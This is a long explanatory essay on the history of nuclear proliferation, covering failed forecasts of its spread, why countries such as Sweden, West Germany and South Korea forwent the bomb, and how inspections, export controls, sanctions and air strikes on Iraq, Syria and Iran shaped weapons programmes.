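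Academic forecasts from the same period were even more pessimistic. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five regional chains through which nuclear weapons might spread, one of which ran from India through Pakistan and Iran to Brazil and Argentina. Several commentators in the 1970s treated it as certain that Japan would build the bomb unless the United States renewed its security guarantee. By the early 1980s experts thought Japan would probably not build it, even though they expected the superpowers' arms race to distract the United States from strengthening its guarantees.

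Lavoy summarises a September 1985 memorandum from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates. The council concluded that the incentives to build the bomb in developing countries "have not been as strong as once thought". It added that where incentives had changed over the previous decade, the drawbacks had almost always grown and the expected gains had fallen. The council therefore thought both that earlier forecasters had misread other governments and that conditions had since become less favourable to the bomb. Lavoy attributes part of the change to the superpowers' joint effort against proliferation, and part to the declining appeal of nuclear power, which had little to do with anyone's warnings.

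Experts were still overestimating the speed of proliferation twenty years later. In 2004 and 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists, who predicted as many as seven new nuclear states by 2016. Robinson says there were none. This is correct only if North Korea, which first tested in 2006, already counted as a nuclear state during the survey. Even if North Korea counts as new, the highest prediction was too high by six.

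### A history of spread

Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that experts kept making the same mistake because they had come to see nuclear history as a history of spread. He traces this partly to the word "proliferation", a term from biology that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. The word suggests that nuclear weapons spread the way cells multiply, by themselves and with each division leading to the next, and it evokes the uncontrolled growth of cancer. But governments have to decide to build a bomb, and they can change their minds.

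Pelopidas thinks that this picture makes experts remember the countries that surprised them by building the bomb and forget those that surprised them by giving up. He counts at most 39 countries that ever engaged in nuclear activities with a possible military use, about a fifth of the members of the United Nations. Of those that wanted the weapon, 28 gave up and ten succeeded. By his count, the number of nuclear states fell from eleven in 1991 to seven in 1996. Three of the four that left the list, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, had inherited Soviet weapons and returned them to Russia. The fourth, South Africa, dismantled weapons it had built itself, so the number of nuclear states that had built their own weapons fell from eight to seven.

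His main example against the chain reaction is Egypt, which gave up its nuclear ambitions around the start of the 1970s, when Israel's programme had become better known and Egypt had recently lost a war to Israel. The example is less clear than he suggests, because according to Lavoy, President Nasser had asked both the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, and both had refused.

Pelopidas also sees a problem with the idea that the warnings worked. Anyone who believes the bomb naturally spreads will treat each year without a new nuclear state as a success for existing policy and each new nuclear state as a reason for more of it, so no outcome could count against the policy. He points out that Britain and France built the bomb despite an American guarantee, while many countries without one never did. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation worries that such warnings could be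 self-fulfilling, because talk of an unavoidable domino effect gives other countries in the Middle East an excuse to start their own programmes.

Better theory has not made prediction much easier. The review essay *Divining Nuclear Intentions* argues that projections are rarely based on empirical research or theory, and praises the political scientist Etel Solingen's comparison of East Asia and the Middle East as an exception. Solingen criticises the idea of a chain reaction, but Pelopidas notes that even she sometimes slips into fearing one in Southeast Asia. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested the statistical models used to explain proliferation. He found that they had little predictive power and that few of the proposed causes held up across different versions of the models.

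### Reasons to expect faster spread

Robinson's own forecast is that the era of proliferation is "most likely over" if present conditions last, including American protection of allies. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020), written for two Washington research institutes, argues that this and other restraints are weakening. It says that allies are losing confidence in American promises, neighbours and rivals are becoming more threatening, and more countries have authoritarian leaders, who face less opposition at home if they want the bomb. It also expects sanctions to lose force as countries find ways around them. It adds that the United States has less influence over who buys reactors and on what terms, that prospects for arms control are poor, and that rivalry with Russia and China makes it harder for the great powers to cooperate against proliferation.

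Brewer and colleagues looked ahead 10 to 20 years and examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey in detail, but deliberately did not predict how many countries would build the bomb. This avoids Kennedy's mistake, but it also means that nobody can test the forecast by counting nuclear states. Readers can more easily check whether the restraints have weakened, for example by asking whether allies still trust American guarantees and whether sanctions still hurt.

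## Why did most countries that could build the bomb decide not to?

Many more countries have been able to make fissile material than have built the bomb. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) counted the countries that had a plant for enriching uranium or for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing) at any time between 1939 and 2012. They found 31, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons: the nine that have them now, and South Africa.

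That leaves 21 countries with the means but no bomb. The count is generous because it includes any country with even one laboratory-scale plant, and some of these plants could make only small amounts of plutonium. But many of the 21 had seriously considered weapons. In the same dataset, 22 of the 31 countries built at least one plant with some military purpose, so about a dozen of the 21 did so and then either stopped or failed.

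Commercial pressures may soon give more countries the ability to build the bomb. Russia has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reported in January that countries were considering building their own enrichment plants as insurance against a shortage.

In a 1996 article, *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three models of why states build the bomb. A government may want it to meet a foreign threat, to satisfy powerful groups at home, or as a symbol of a modern state. Each model also suggests why a government might do without the bomb. An ally may protect the country, powerful groups at home may not want the bomb, or the symbol may have lost its appeal. All three reasons played a part in Sweden, which McNamara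 thought in 1963 could test a bomb sooner than almost any other country.

### How far Sweden got

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Swedish military leaders asked their new research agency, FOA, how Sweden might use the technology. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how FOA then worked on the weapon while a state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, built civilian reactors that could also supply plutonium. The reactors would use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Sweden had plenty of low-grade uranium, so it would not need to buy enriched fuel from the United States. The planners wanted 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invasion.

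*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), an earlier study based on FOA's declassified files, concludes that by 1955 Sweden could have built a weapon if it had had the plutonium. But between 1960 and 1967 FOA had only about 600 grams, far less than a bomb needs, and had borrowed it from another European country. Atomenergi bought land for a reprocessing plant but never built the plant. Planners were also about 50 tons short of heavy water that came without foreign inspection, and the aircraft meant to carry the bombs needed further work.

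Using civilian reactors saved money, but the weapon couldn't be built until they were ready. In 1959 Swedish planners thought the first device could be ready in 1966, but by 1962 they had moved the date to 1972. In 1963 they allowed seven years between a decision and production, far more than McNamara's estimate for a first Swedish test. Production takes longer than a single test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the Swedes knew which plants they still lacked and were clearly less optimistic.

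Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, did the most to stop the programme, although he had at first wanted the bomb. His party was divided, and its women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, firmly opposed the bomb. In 1956 Erlander persuaded the party's board to postpone the decision. Two years later parliament funded "protection research", meaning research into defence against a nuclear attack, and ruled out work aimed directly at designing a weapon. Jonter finds that FOA went beyond these limits at least a few times, for example by commissioning detailed costings for plutonium production. Postponement also suited supporters of the bomb, because technical work could continue.

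However, the delay helped the opponents more. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported the bomb and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, 17 percent supported it and 69 percent opposed it. The armed services were also divided over money. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of it, and some in the air force worried that paying for the bomb would mean losing a new fighter. Erlander told the foreign minister in 1961 that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. In 1966 the government refused to fund the preparations the military had asked for, which in practice ended the programme, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty two years later.

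American policy made it easier to decide against the bomb. The United States lowered the price of enriched uranium, which it sold only to buyers who promised not to use it for weapons. Once that fuel was cheap, heavy-water reactors no longer made commercial sense, and the military would have had to pay for a reactor of its own. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the American Atomic Energy Commission, told a Swedish scientist in 1963 that the low price had no political motive, but Jonter's later article describes it as a deliberate measure against proliferation.

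Cole (1996) concludes in *Atomic Bombast* that politics ended the Swedish programme, not a lack of technology. This is right about the final decision, but the technology affected the politics. If the plutonium had been ready in 1958, when opinion was still fairly evenly divided, Erlander would have found it much harder to put off a decision.

### Protection by an ally

A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one. If the weaker state believes the promise, it has less reason to accept the cost and risks of its own bomb.

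The simplest test, whether protected countries left the bomb alone, does not favour this explanation. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, notes that about thirty countries have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, and that more than half of them were aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had considered them by the 1970s, against one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. But danger leads countries both to seek guarantees and to want the bomb, so comparing protected countries with unprotected ones is a poor test of whether guarantees work.

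The effect of an American security guarantee is easier to see by following one country as its guarantee changes. In July 1956 rumours spread that the United States would cut its army by a third, and West Germany soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. South Korea began to seek the bomb after President Nixon unexpectedly announced that an American division would leave. Japan reexamined its guarantee after the Chinese nuclear test of 1964, but invested seriously in nuclear technology only when an American withdrawal from Vietnam, and perhaps from East Asia, became likely. Lanoszka argues from such cases that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the troops stationed on their soil. Norway fits this argument less well because it bordered the Soviet Union and refused American bases, yet showed hardly any interest in the bomb. This was probably because its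 terrain made invasion difficult and its politicians wanted to avoid provoking Moscow.

A guarantee also influences a country only if that country believes it is protected. In 1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States extend to South Korea the "nuclear umbrella" that already covered Japan. The American ambassador was astonished, because South Korea had a defence treaty and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Sweden was neutral and had no such promise. The US National Security Council had decided in 1960 that the United States should be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedes. Swedish commanders nonetheless seem to have concluded that the umbrella covered Sweden, which made it easier to give up the bomb.

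Pelopidas cites France and Britain as countries that built the bomb despite a guarantee. France is the clearer case, because Britain decided to build its bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. France was a founding member of NATO, and its government began organised work towards a weapon at the end of 1954. French leaders had been disappointed that year when the United States did not use nuclear weapons to help them in Indochina. In 1956 the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. In 1959 Charles de Gaulle asked President Eisenhower whether his successors would risk the destruction of American cities to keep Paris free. No promise could fully settle this question, because an American president would have to decide during a war.

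West Germans could have doubted the American guarantee too, so such doubts cannot fully explain why France built the bomb and West Germany did not. Lanoszka points to economic strength. France's economy was growing about twice as fast as Britain's, and by 1965 France was putting pressure on the dollar, so the United States had little to threaten it with. Britain kept its bomb but came to rely on American missiles.

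### Threats to withdraw protection

Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, which examines West Germany from 1954 to 1969, starts from the premise that if nobody can fully trust a security guarantee, an ally in danger will always have some interest in the bomb. Gerzhoy argues that the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally pursues the bomb and promise to stay if it stops. The threat should work best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did.

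Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds the West German evidence convincing and thinks the theory explains something that reassurance alone cannot, since twelve of the 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, some despite large American garrisons. But Miller asks how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. West Germany already had hundreds of thousands of American troops, yet it became interested in the bomb again when President Johnson dropped the plan for a shared NATO nuclear force.

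Lanoszka makes the more basic objection that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, a threat to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. Gerzhoy answers that the threat comes with a promise of protection if the ally gives up the bomb, but the ally has to believe this promise from a government that has just threatened to leave. Lanoszka accepts that the alliance limited what West Germany could do, but gives more weight than Gerzhoy to domestic politics and prestige in explaining why it renounced the bomb.

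It is hard to establish from the records what the United States actually threatened to do if South Korea pursued the bomb. In several accounts, mostly from interviews many years later, American officials warned President Park Chung Hee's government in 1975 and 1976 that the whole alliance was at stake, but Lanoszka found no document containing a clear threat to end it. The British ambassador in Seoul recorded at the time that, according to his American colleague, the United States would cut off economic assistance and remove its nuclear weapons if the Koreans went ahead. That threat was severe, and more believable than ending the alliance, which would have unsettled all of East Asia. South Korea also relied on the United States for its civilian reactors and their fuel, and its weapons programme was still at an early stage when it gave way.

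The settlement soon came under strain. Jimmy Carter, who became president in 1977, planned to withdraw all of the roughly 40,000 American troops. South Korea set up a new institute for research into reprocessing and nuclear fuel, and its foreign minister hinted that the country might make its own decision about the bomb. Carter wanted to warn Park that building nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but the threat was weak because he was already planning to remove the troops. He eventually dropped the withdrawal plan. Even so, South Korea carried out experiments in the early 1980s that violated international safeguards.

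Taiwan was even more persistent. It started a weapons programme in 1967, and by late 1974 CIA analysts thought it could make a device in about five years. After repeated American protests, it agreed during the Carter administration to stop work on the relevant technology and hand over its plutonium. In 1978 the Americans discovered a secret enrichment programme and shut it down. Taiwan began building another facility suitable for reprocessing experiments in the 1980s, but Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, defected and revealed it. Miller credits the threat of sanctions for Taiwan's restraint, while Lanoszka credits American intelligence, because Taiwan resumed work even after it knew what the penalties were. Both explanations can be right, since the threat of sanctions deters a government only if it expects to be caught.

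Pressure therefore kept both countries from getting the bomb, although neither lost interest quickly. It probably explains much less about why countries such as Australia and Norway didn't build one, since the United States put little or no pressure on them.

### Leaders and voters at home

Etel Solingen explains nuclear restraint by how leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on exports, foreign investment and loans have much to lose from a weapons programme that frightens investors and trading partners, while those who depend on protected industries and nationalist supporters have less to lose and may gain from defying foreigners. South Korea seems to fit this explanation well, since almost all its foreign investment came from the United States and Japan, and the United States accounted for most of its debt and trade.

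But Park pursued the bomb and export-led growth at the same time, and Lanoszka finds little evidence that he gave up the bomb to protect growth. In one of Solingen's main quotations, Park opposes activities that "drain or waste our natural resources", but it isn't clear that he was talking about nuclear weapons. Economic openness may have mattered mostly because it gave the United States economic leverage over South Korea.

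Australia is better evidence that domestic politics can be decisive. It tried to buy tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963, and later began to explore making its own. Prime Minister John Gorton's government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but looked for ways around it. Gorton then lost the party leadership, and the Labor Party won power and ratified the treaty in 1973. Labor favoured disarmament and wanted to spend the money on health care and universities. Britain was withdrawing its forces from Southeast Asia and the United States was leaving Vietnam, so a theory based only on security would have predicted more interest in the bomb. Japan also ratified largely for domestic reasons, according to Lanoszka, and the United States put little pressure on it. Japan kept its enrichment and reprocessing plants.

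Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that most leaders do not want the bomb, because it is such a leap into the unknown. The exceptions are "oppositional nationalists", who combine a deep fear of a foreign enemy with intense pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. Few leaders are like this, which would explain why so few countries have seriously tried to build the bomb. Hymans classified leaders by analysing their speeches, to avoid simply applying the label to anyone who wanted the bomb.

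De Gaulle matches the description, but French work on the bomb began years before he returned to power in 1958. In South Korea, the safeguards violations continued after Park's assassination in 1979. A leader's character may better explain why a programme speeds up or survives opposition than why officials started one. Erlander is a different kind of counterexample because he wanted the bomb for years and then changed his mind after long discussions with scientists and colleagues.

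### Prestige and cost

In the 1940s the bomb was a mark of a great power. The chief scientist of the British programme called it "the discriminative test for a first class power". By the 1960s a country could also gain standing by refusing it. Sweden, for example, joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962, and its chief negotiator, Alva Myrdal, later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have done more to limit their spread than guarantees, controls or sanctions. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the 1967 treaty that made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Such treaties also help countries show their neighbours that they do not want the bomb. Without that reassurance, the neighbours might arm as a precaution.

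The norm against nuclear weapons is hard to separate from the decisions that created it. Many governments joined the treaties because they did not want nuclear weapons, so their membership does not show that the norm restrained them. Sweden had in practice given up its programme before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The norm probably matters more for later governments, which would have to break a promise that almost every other country has kept.

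The political scientist John Mueller gives a simpler explanation in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He argues that nuclear weapons are expensive and have been of very little use to the countries that own them, so most governments sensibly spend the money on something else. Cole's account of Sweden supports this. The Soviet Union warned the Swedes that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders came to think a bomb would make their country a more likely target. Cole also says Sweden could not afford a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once.

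The Swedish military's own figures make that last claim doubtful. A 1962 study estimated that 100 weapons and the means to deliver them would cost between 1.1 and 2 billion kronor, or about 5 percent of the defence budget if spread over 1965–75. It concluded that the military could pay this without significant cuts elsewhere. The people who wrote it wanted the bomb and may have been too optimistic, but Sweden could have afforded even twice the amount if it had made the bomb a priority. Much poorer countries, including Pakistan and North Korea, later found the money. Cost is therefore a good reason to refuse a weapon of doubtful value, but it rarely stops a government that believes it needs the weapon to survive.

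### What the statistics add

Two statistical studies compared many countries over several decades. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) found that countries were more likely to move towards the bomb if they were richer (up to a point), faced serious threats, lacked a great power's security guarantee and had less open economies. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) found that security threats and technical ability helped predict which countries started programmes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, though that may be partly because countries with little interest in the bomb were more willing to join.

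Small annual effects can matter a great deal over decades. Suppose a threatened country has a 1 percent chance of starting a programme each year, and a guarantee halves it. No one would notice the difference in a single country over a few years, but across 27 protected countries over forty years it would mean about five fewer programmes. Only ten countries have ever built the bomb, however, so coding a few cases differently can change the results. This may be one reason such models did so badly in Bell's tests.

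### Allies in doubt

If guarantees matter, the loss of confidence in American promises that Brewer and colleagues described should make protected countries more interested in the bomb. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian research institute PIR Center, ranks South Korea, one of these protected countries, among those most likely to build the bomb next. But President Lee Jae-myung has told President Trump that South Korea has no plans to do so, and the country has no enrichment or reprocessing plants.

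Poland and Saudi Arabia have looked for other protectors. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones, and that he was discussing with France whether French nuclear weapons could protect Poland. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan, under which each treats an attack on the other as an attack on itself. One would expect both responses if governments see a guarantee as a substitute for their own bomb.

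A worried government can also acquire the means to build the bomb and stop there. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other states are less likely to start military disputes with countries that have this capability, known as nuclear latency, but this is a correlation, and those countries may be safer for other reasons. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann returned to the argument that countries can sometimes get the benefits of nuclear deterrence without building a weapon. If governments come to believe this, falling trust in American protection may lead to more enrichment plants long before another nuclear test.

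## How far did controls, sanctions and attacks hold back the countries that tried?

By Fuhrmann and Tkach's figures, about a dozen countries built an enrichment or reprocessing plant with some military purpose but never got the bomb. Some changed their minds for their own reasons. Others faced inspectors, suppliers who refused to sell, sanctions or air strikes. It is hard to tell how much each mattered, because foreign governments usually tried several at once.

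### What inspectors can and cannot do

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards, members without nuclear weapons tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material they have, give it the design of each facility, and let inspectors check both. Inspectors can't stop a government from taking the material for a weapon, but they can make it likely that other governments find out in time to react. The accounting can be precise. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent uranium-235. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it.

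Under standard safeguards, inspectors mainly check what a country declares. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, and that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. Iraq had done some of the work at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The agency responded with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. About 140 countries have accepted the protocol, which is voluntary.

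Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. It also stopped following a rule that requires a government to share the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, a government could wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when the plant might be almost finished.

When inspectors catch a country cheating, the result still depends on what other governments do. In 1992 samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

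North Korea is the only country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and then built the bomb. This makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because the governments that most wanted the bomb had good reason to stay out. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed out for many years, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Robichaud compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence", because it was more a signal than a barrier.

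### Suppliers after the Indian test

India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Later that year, a group of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, then began meeting in London to agree on stricter rules. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into their own export laws.

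Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea in 1976 and to Pakistan in 1978. South Korea never got a plant. Pakistan, however, had already begun work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and separately bought many of the parts, which export lists often did not cover, from European companies.

Iraq also bought industrial equipment abroad for its secret programme in the 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control such "dual-use" goods, which have civilian and nuclear uses, only in 1992, after inspectors had found what Iraq had bought. The controls therefore tended to block the methods of earlier buyers. The group also relaxed its rules for the sake of other interests. In 2008, at the request of the United States, it exempted India from its main condition of supply, although it had been formed in response to India's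 1974 nuclear test.

### Help from other governments

Export controls fail if a capable supplier wants the buyer to succeed. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied "sensitive nuclear assistance", which he defined as helping another country design a weapon or build an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or giving it weapons-grade material. France helped Israel, the Soviet Union helped China until around 1960, and China helped Pakistan. Kroenig found that countries that received such help were more likely to get the bomb.

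His explanation is mostly strategic. A government is more likely to help a country that threatens a shared enemy, and less likely to help one it could otherwise attack or coerce, because the bomb would take away that advantage. This would explain why the United States, which could send forces almost anywhere, usually opposed the spread of the bomb even to friendly countries, while France and China were sometimes willing to help.

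More controversially, Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that even peaceful nuclear cooperation makes a weapons programme more likely, especially in a country that faces serious threats, because it trains people and makes the bomb seem achievable. But Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Such programmes attract monitoring and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

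The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements, which can cover research reactors and training as well as power stations. India's plutonium came from a research reactor that it did not depend on for electricity. A country that needs imported fuel to generate electricity is in a much weaker position.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan built its enrichment programme around these designs and suppliers, and Khan ran the main laboratory.

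Khan later used this buying network to sell centrifuge technology. From the late 1980s, he and his associates supplied it to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and workshops in several countries. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received weapon design documents. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted without permission. Many specialists doubt this, and Kroenig treats the transfers as help from the Pakistani state.

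Khan's network showed that a customer no longer needed a friendly government with its own enrichment industry to obtain centrifuge technology, but its customers' results varied widely. Iran took about twenty years to build a large enrichment industry from the designs. Libya had done only small-scale tests by October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts, and it gave up its programme that December. North Korea had already produced plutonium without Khan's help.

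### Sanctions that never had to happen

Pakistan and North Korea got the bomb despite sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such cases are the wrong test of whether sanctions work, because the threat of sanctions has deterred other countries from starting programmes. He agrees that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way.

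Suppose twenty governments are interested in the bomb. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade, loans or military aid, and the threat of sanctions deters them. The five that go ahead are those that expect to withstand sanctions, so sanctions mostly fail when the United States imposes them. The threat has prevented three-quarters of the programmes, but someone who looked only at those five cases would conclude that sanctions don't work.

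Miller dates the change to the late 1970s because that was when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. Laws passed in 1976 and 1977 required the United States to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. Miller finds that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start programmes after these laws, and that other countries changed less, as his argument predicts. Supplier controls and treaty membership also expanded in those years, so sanctions probably don't explain the whole change, but it isn't obvious why either would have had a larger effect on countries that depended on the United States.

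Sanctions can sometimes limit an existing programme if the target believes that compliance will bring relief. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. CNAS (2019), a Washington research institute, argues that sanctions become less useful each time the United States punishes an adversary that has limited its programme. Bell (2023), in *The Washington Quarterly*, argues that other governments will trust American promises for longer if both parties in the United States support the policy behind them.

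### Rivals who cooperated, and clients they protected

Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that stopping other countries from getting the bomb was a central aim of American strategy, alongside containing the Soviet Union. He sees treaties, security guarantees, sanctions, export controls and even threats of preventive war as tools of one policy, which the United States used against friends as well as enemies. If he is right, judging each tool separately is misleading. A country that gave up the bomb after an American warning may also have wanted to keep its security guarantee, reactor fuel and loans.

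In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), the political scientist Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe and Jane Vaynman say the superpowers colluded, each restraining its own side so that neither would face more nuclear opponents. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a site in the Kalahari Desert where South Africa was preparing a nuclear test. The Soviets told the Americans, and Western governments made South Africa call off the test. South Africa still built its first weapon a few years later.

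The superpowers cooperated less well against a stronger country. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action to stop the Chinese bomb, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In 1969, when the Soviets were fighting China on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked how the Americans would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and the Americans opposed the idea.

Cooperation also failed when a great power needed the country that was building the bomb. In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang divides the countries that actively sought the bomb by how they dealt with outside opposition. "Sprinters", such as the Soviet Union and France, were strong enough to work fast without much fear of attack. "Sheltered pursuers" relied on a powerful state that was willing to overlook or protect the programme. "Hiders" tried to finish before anyone noticed.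 (He puts countries that stop short of an active effort, but keep the option open, in a separate group of "hedgers".)

Pakistan is his clearest case of shelter. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment work. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Americans needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 they waived the sanctions and offered $3.2 billion in aid. They cut off aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, but by then Pakistan could already build a bomb. The United States also sheltered Israel, and China protected North Korea from the harshest sanctions.

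According to Narang, South Africa was the only hider that succeeded, while Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and South Korea all failed. Secrecy slows a programme because the country has to avoid large purchases and conspicuous buildings, and discovery can be disastrous. But countries hide because they are weak and have no protector, so those weaknesses may explain the failures as much as secrecy does. Narang's categories still help to explain why the same sanctions laws had such different effects on Pakistan and Taiwan.

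### Air strikes on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Iraqi officials had been considering nuclear weapons since the early 1970s, but according to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, they had not organised an effort to build them. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France had promised to shut the reactor down if it found signs of military use.

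Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had detained, and put him to work on enriching uranium. The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later, despite great inefficiency, the country was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

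The raid destroyed Iraq's reactor and gave Saddam a reason to build much more in secret. He might have started a serious programme anyway, since Iraq was already at war with Iran. But the reactor would have been a poor place for it, with French engineers on site and inspectors visiting. The secret programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and United Nations inspectors, with far greater powers than usual, found and destroyed its main facilities.

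Bombing was a poor substitute for those inspectors. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to weaken its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the strikes seem to have hit only one site relevant to nuclear weapons, a plant with machine tools for making centrifuges.

Syria is better evidence that force can work. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped build it. Nobody has found a Syrian attempt to replace it, and civil war broke out in 2011. Syria seems to have relied on a single reactor and a foreign supplier, so one raid could destroy most of its program.

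### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was much larger and more experienced than Iraq's in 1981 or Syria's in 2007. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day and continued until 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating (Murphy, Reuters, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they destroyed 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, 2025, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*).

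The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed within hours. Later strikes severely damaged a plant that made heavy water. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reported in June that the two sides had agreed to halt the fighting, but in late November Cook's *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026) still described the conflict as ongoing.

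The most serious uncertainty concerns Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which by an IAEA yardstick would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency and Western governments believe that most of it is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody has been able to check. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) cites a CNN report that Iran was collapsing the tunnels and mining the entrances. This would make the uranium harder to seize or to remove under a deal, and Iran could say that it can't reach the uranium either.

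Iran may also have kept some ability to enrich uranium. It declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the first attack, and inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

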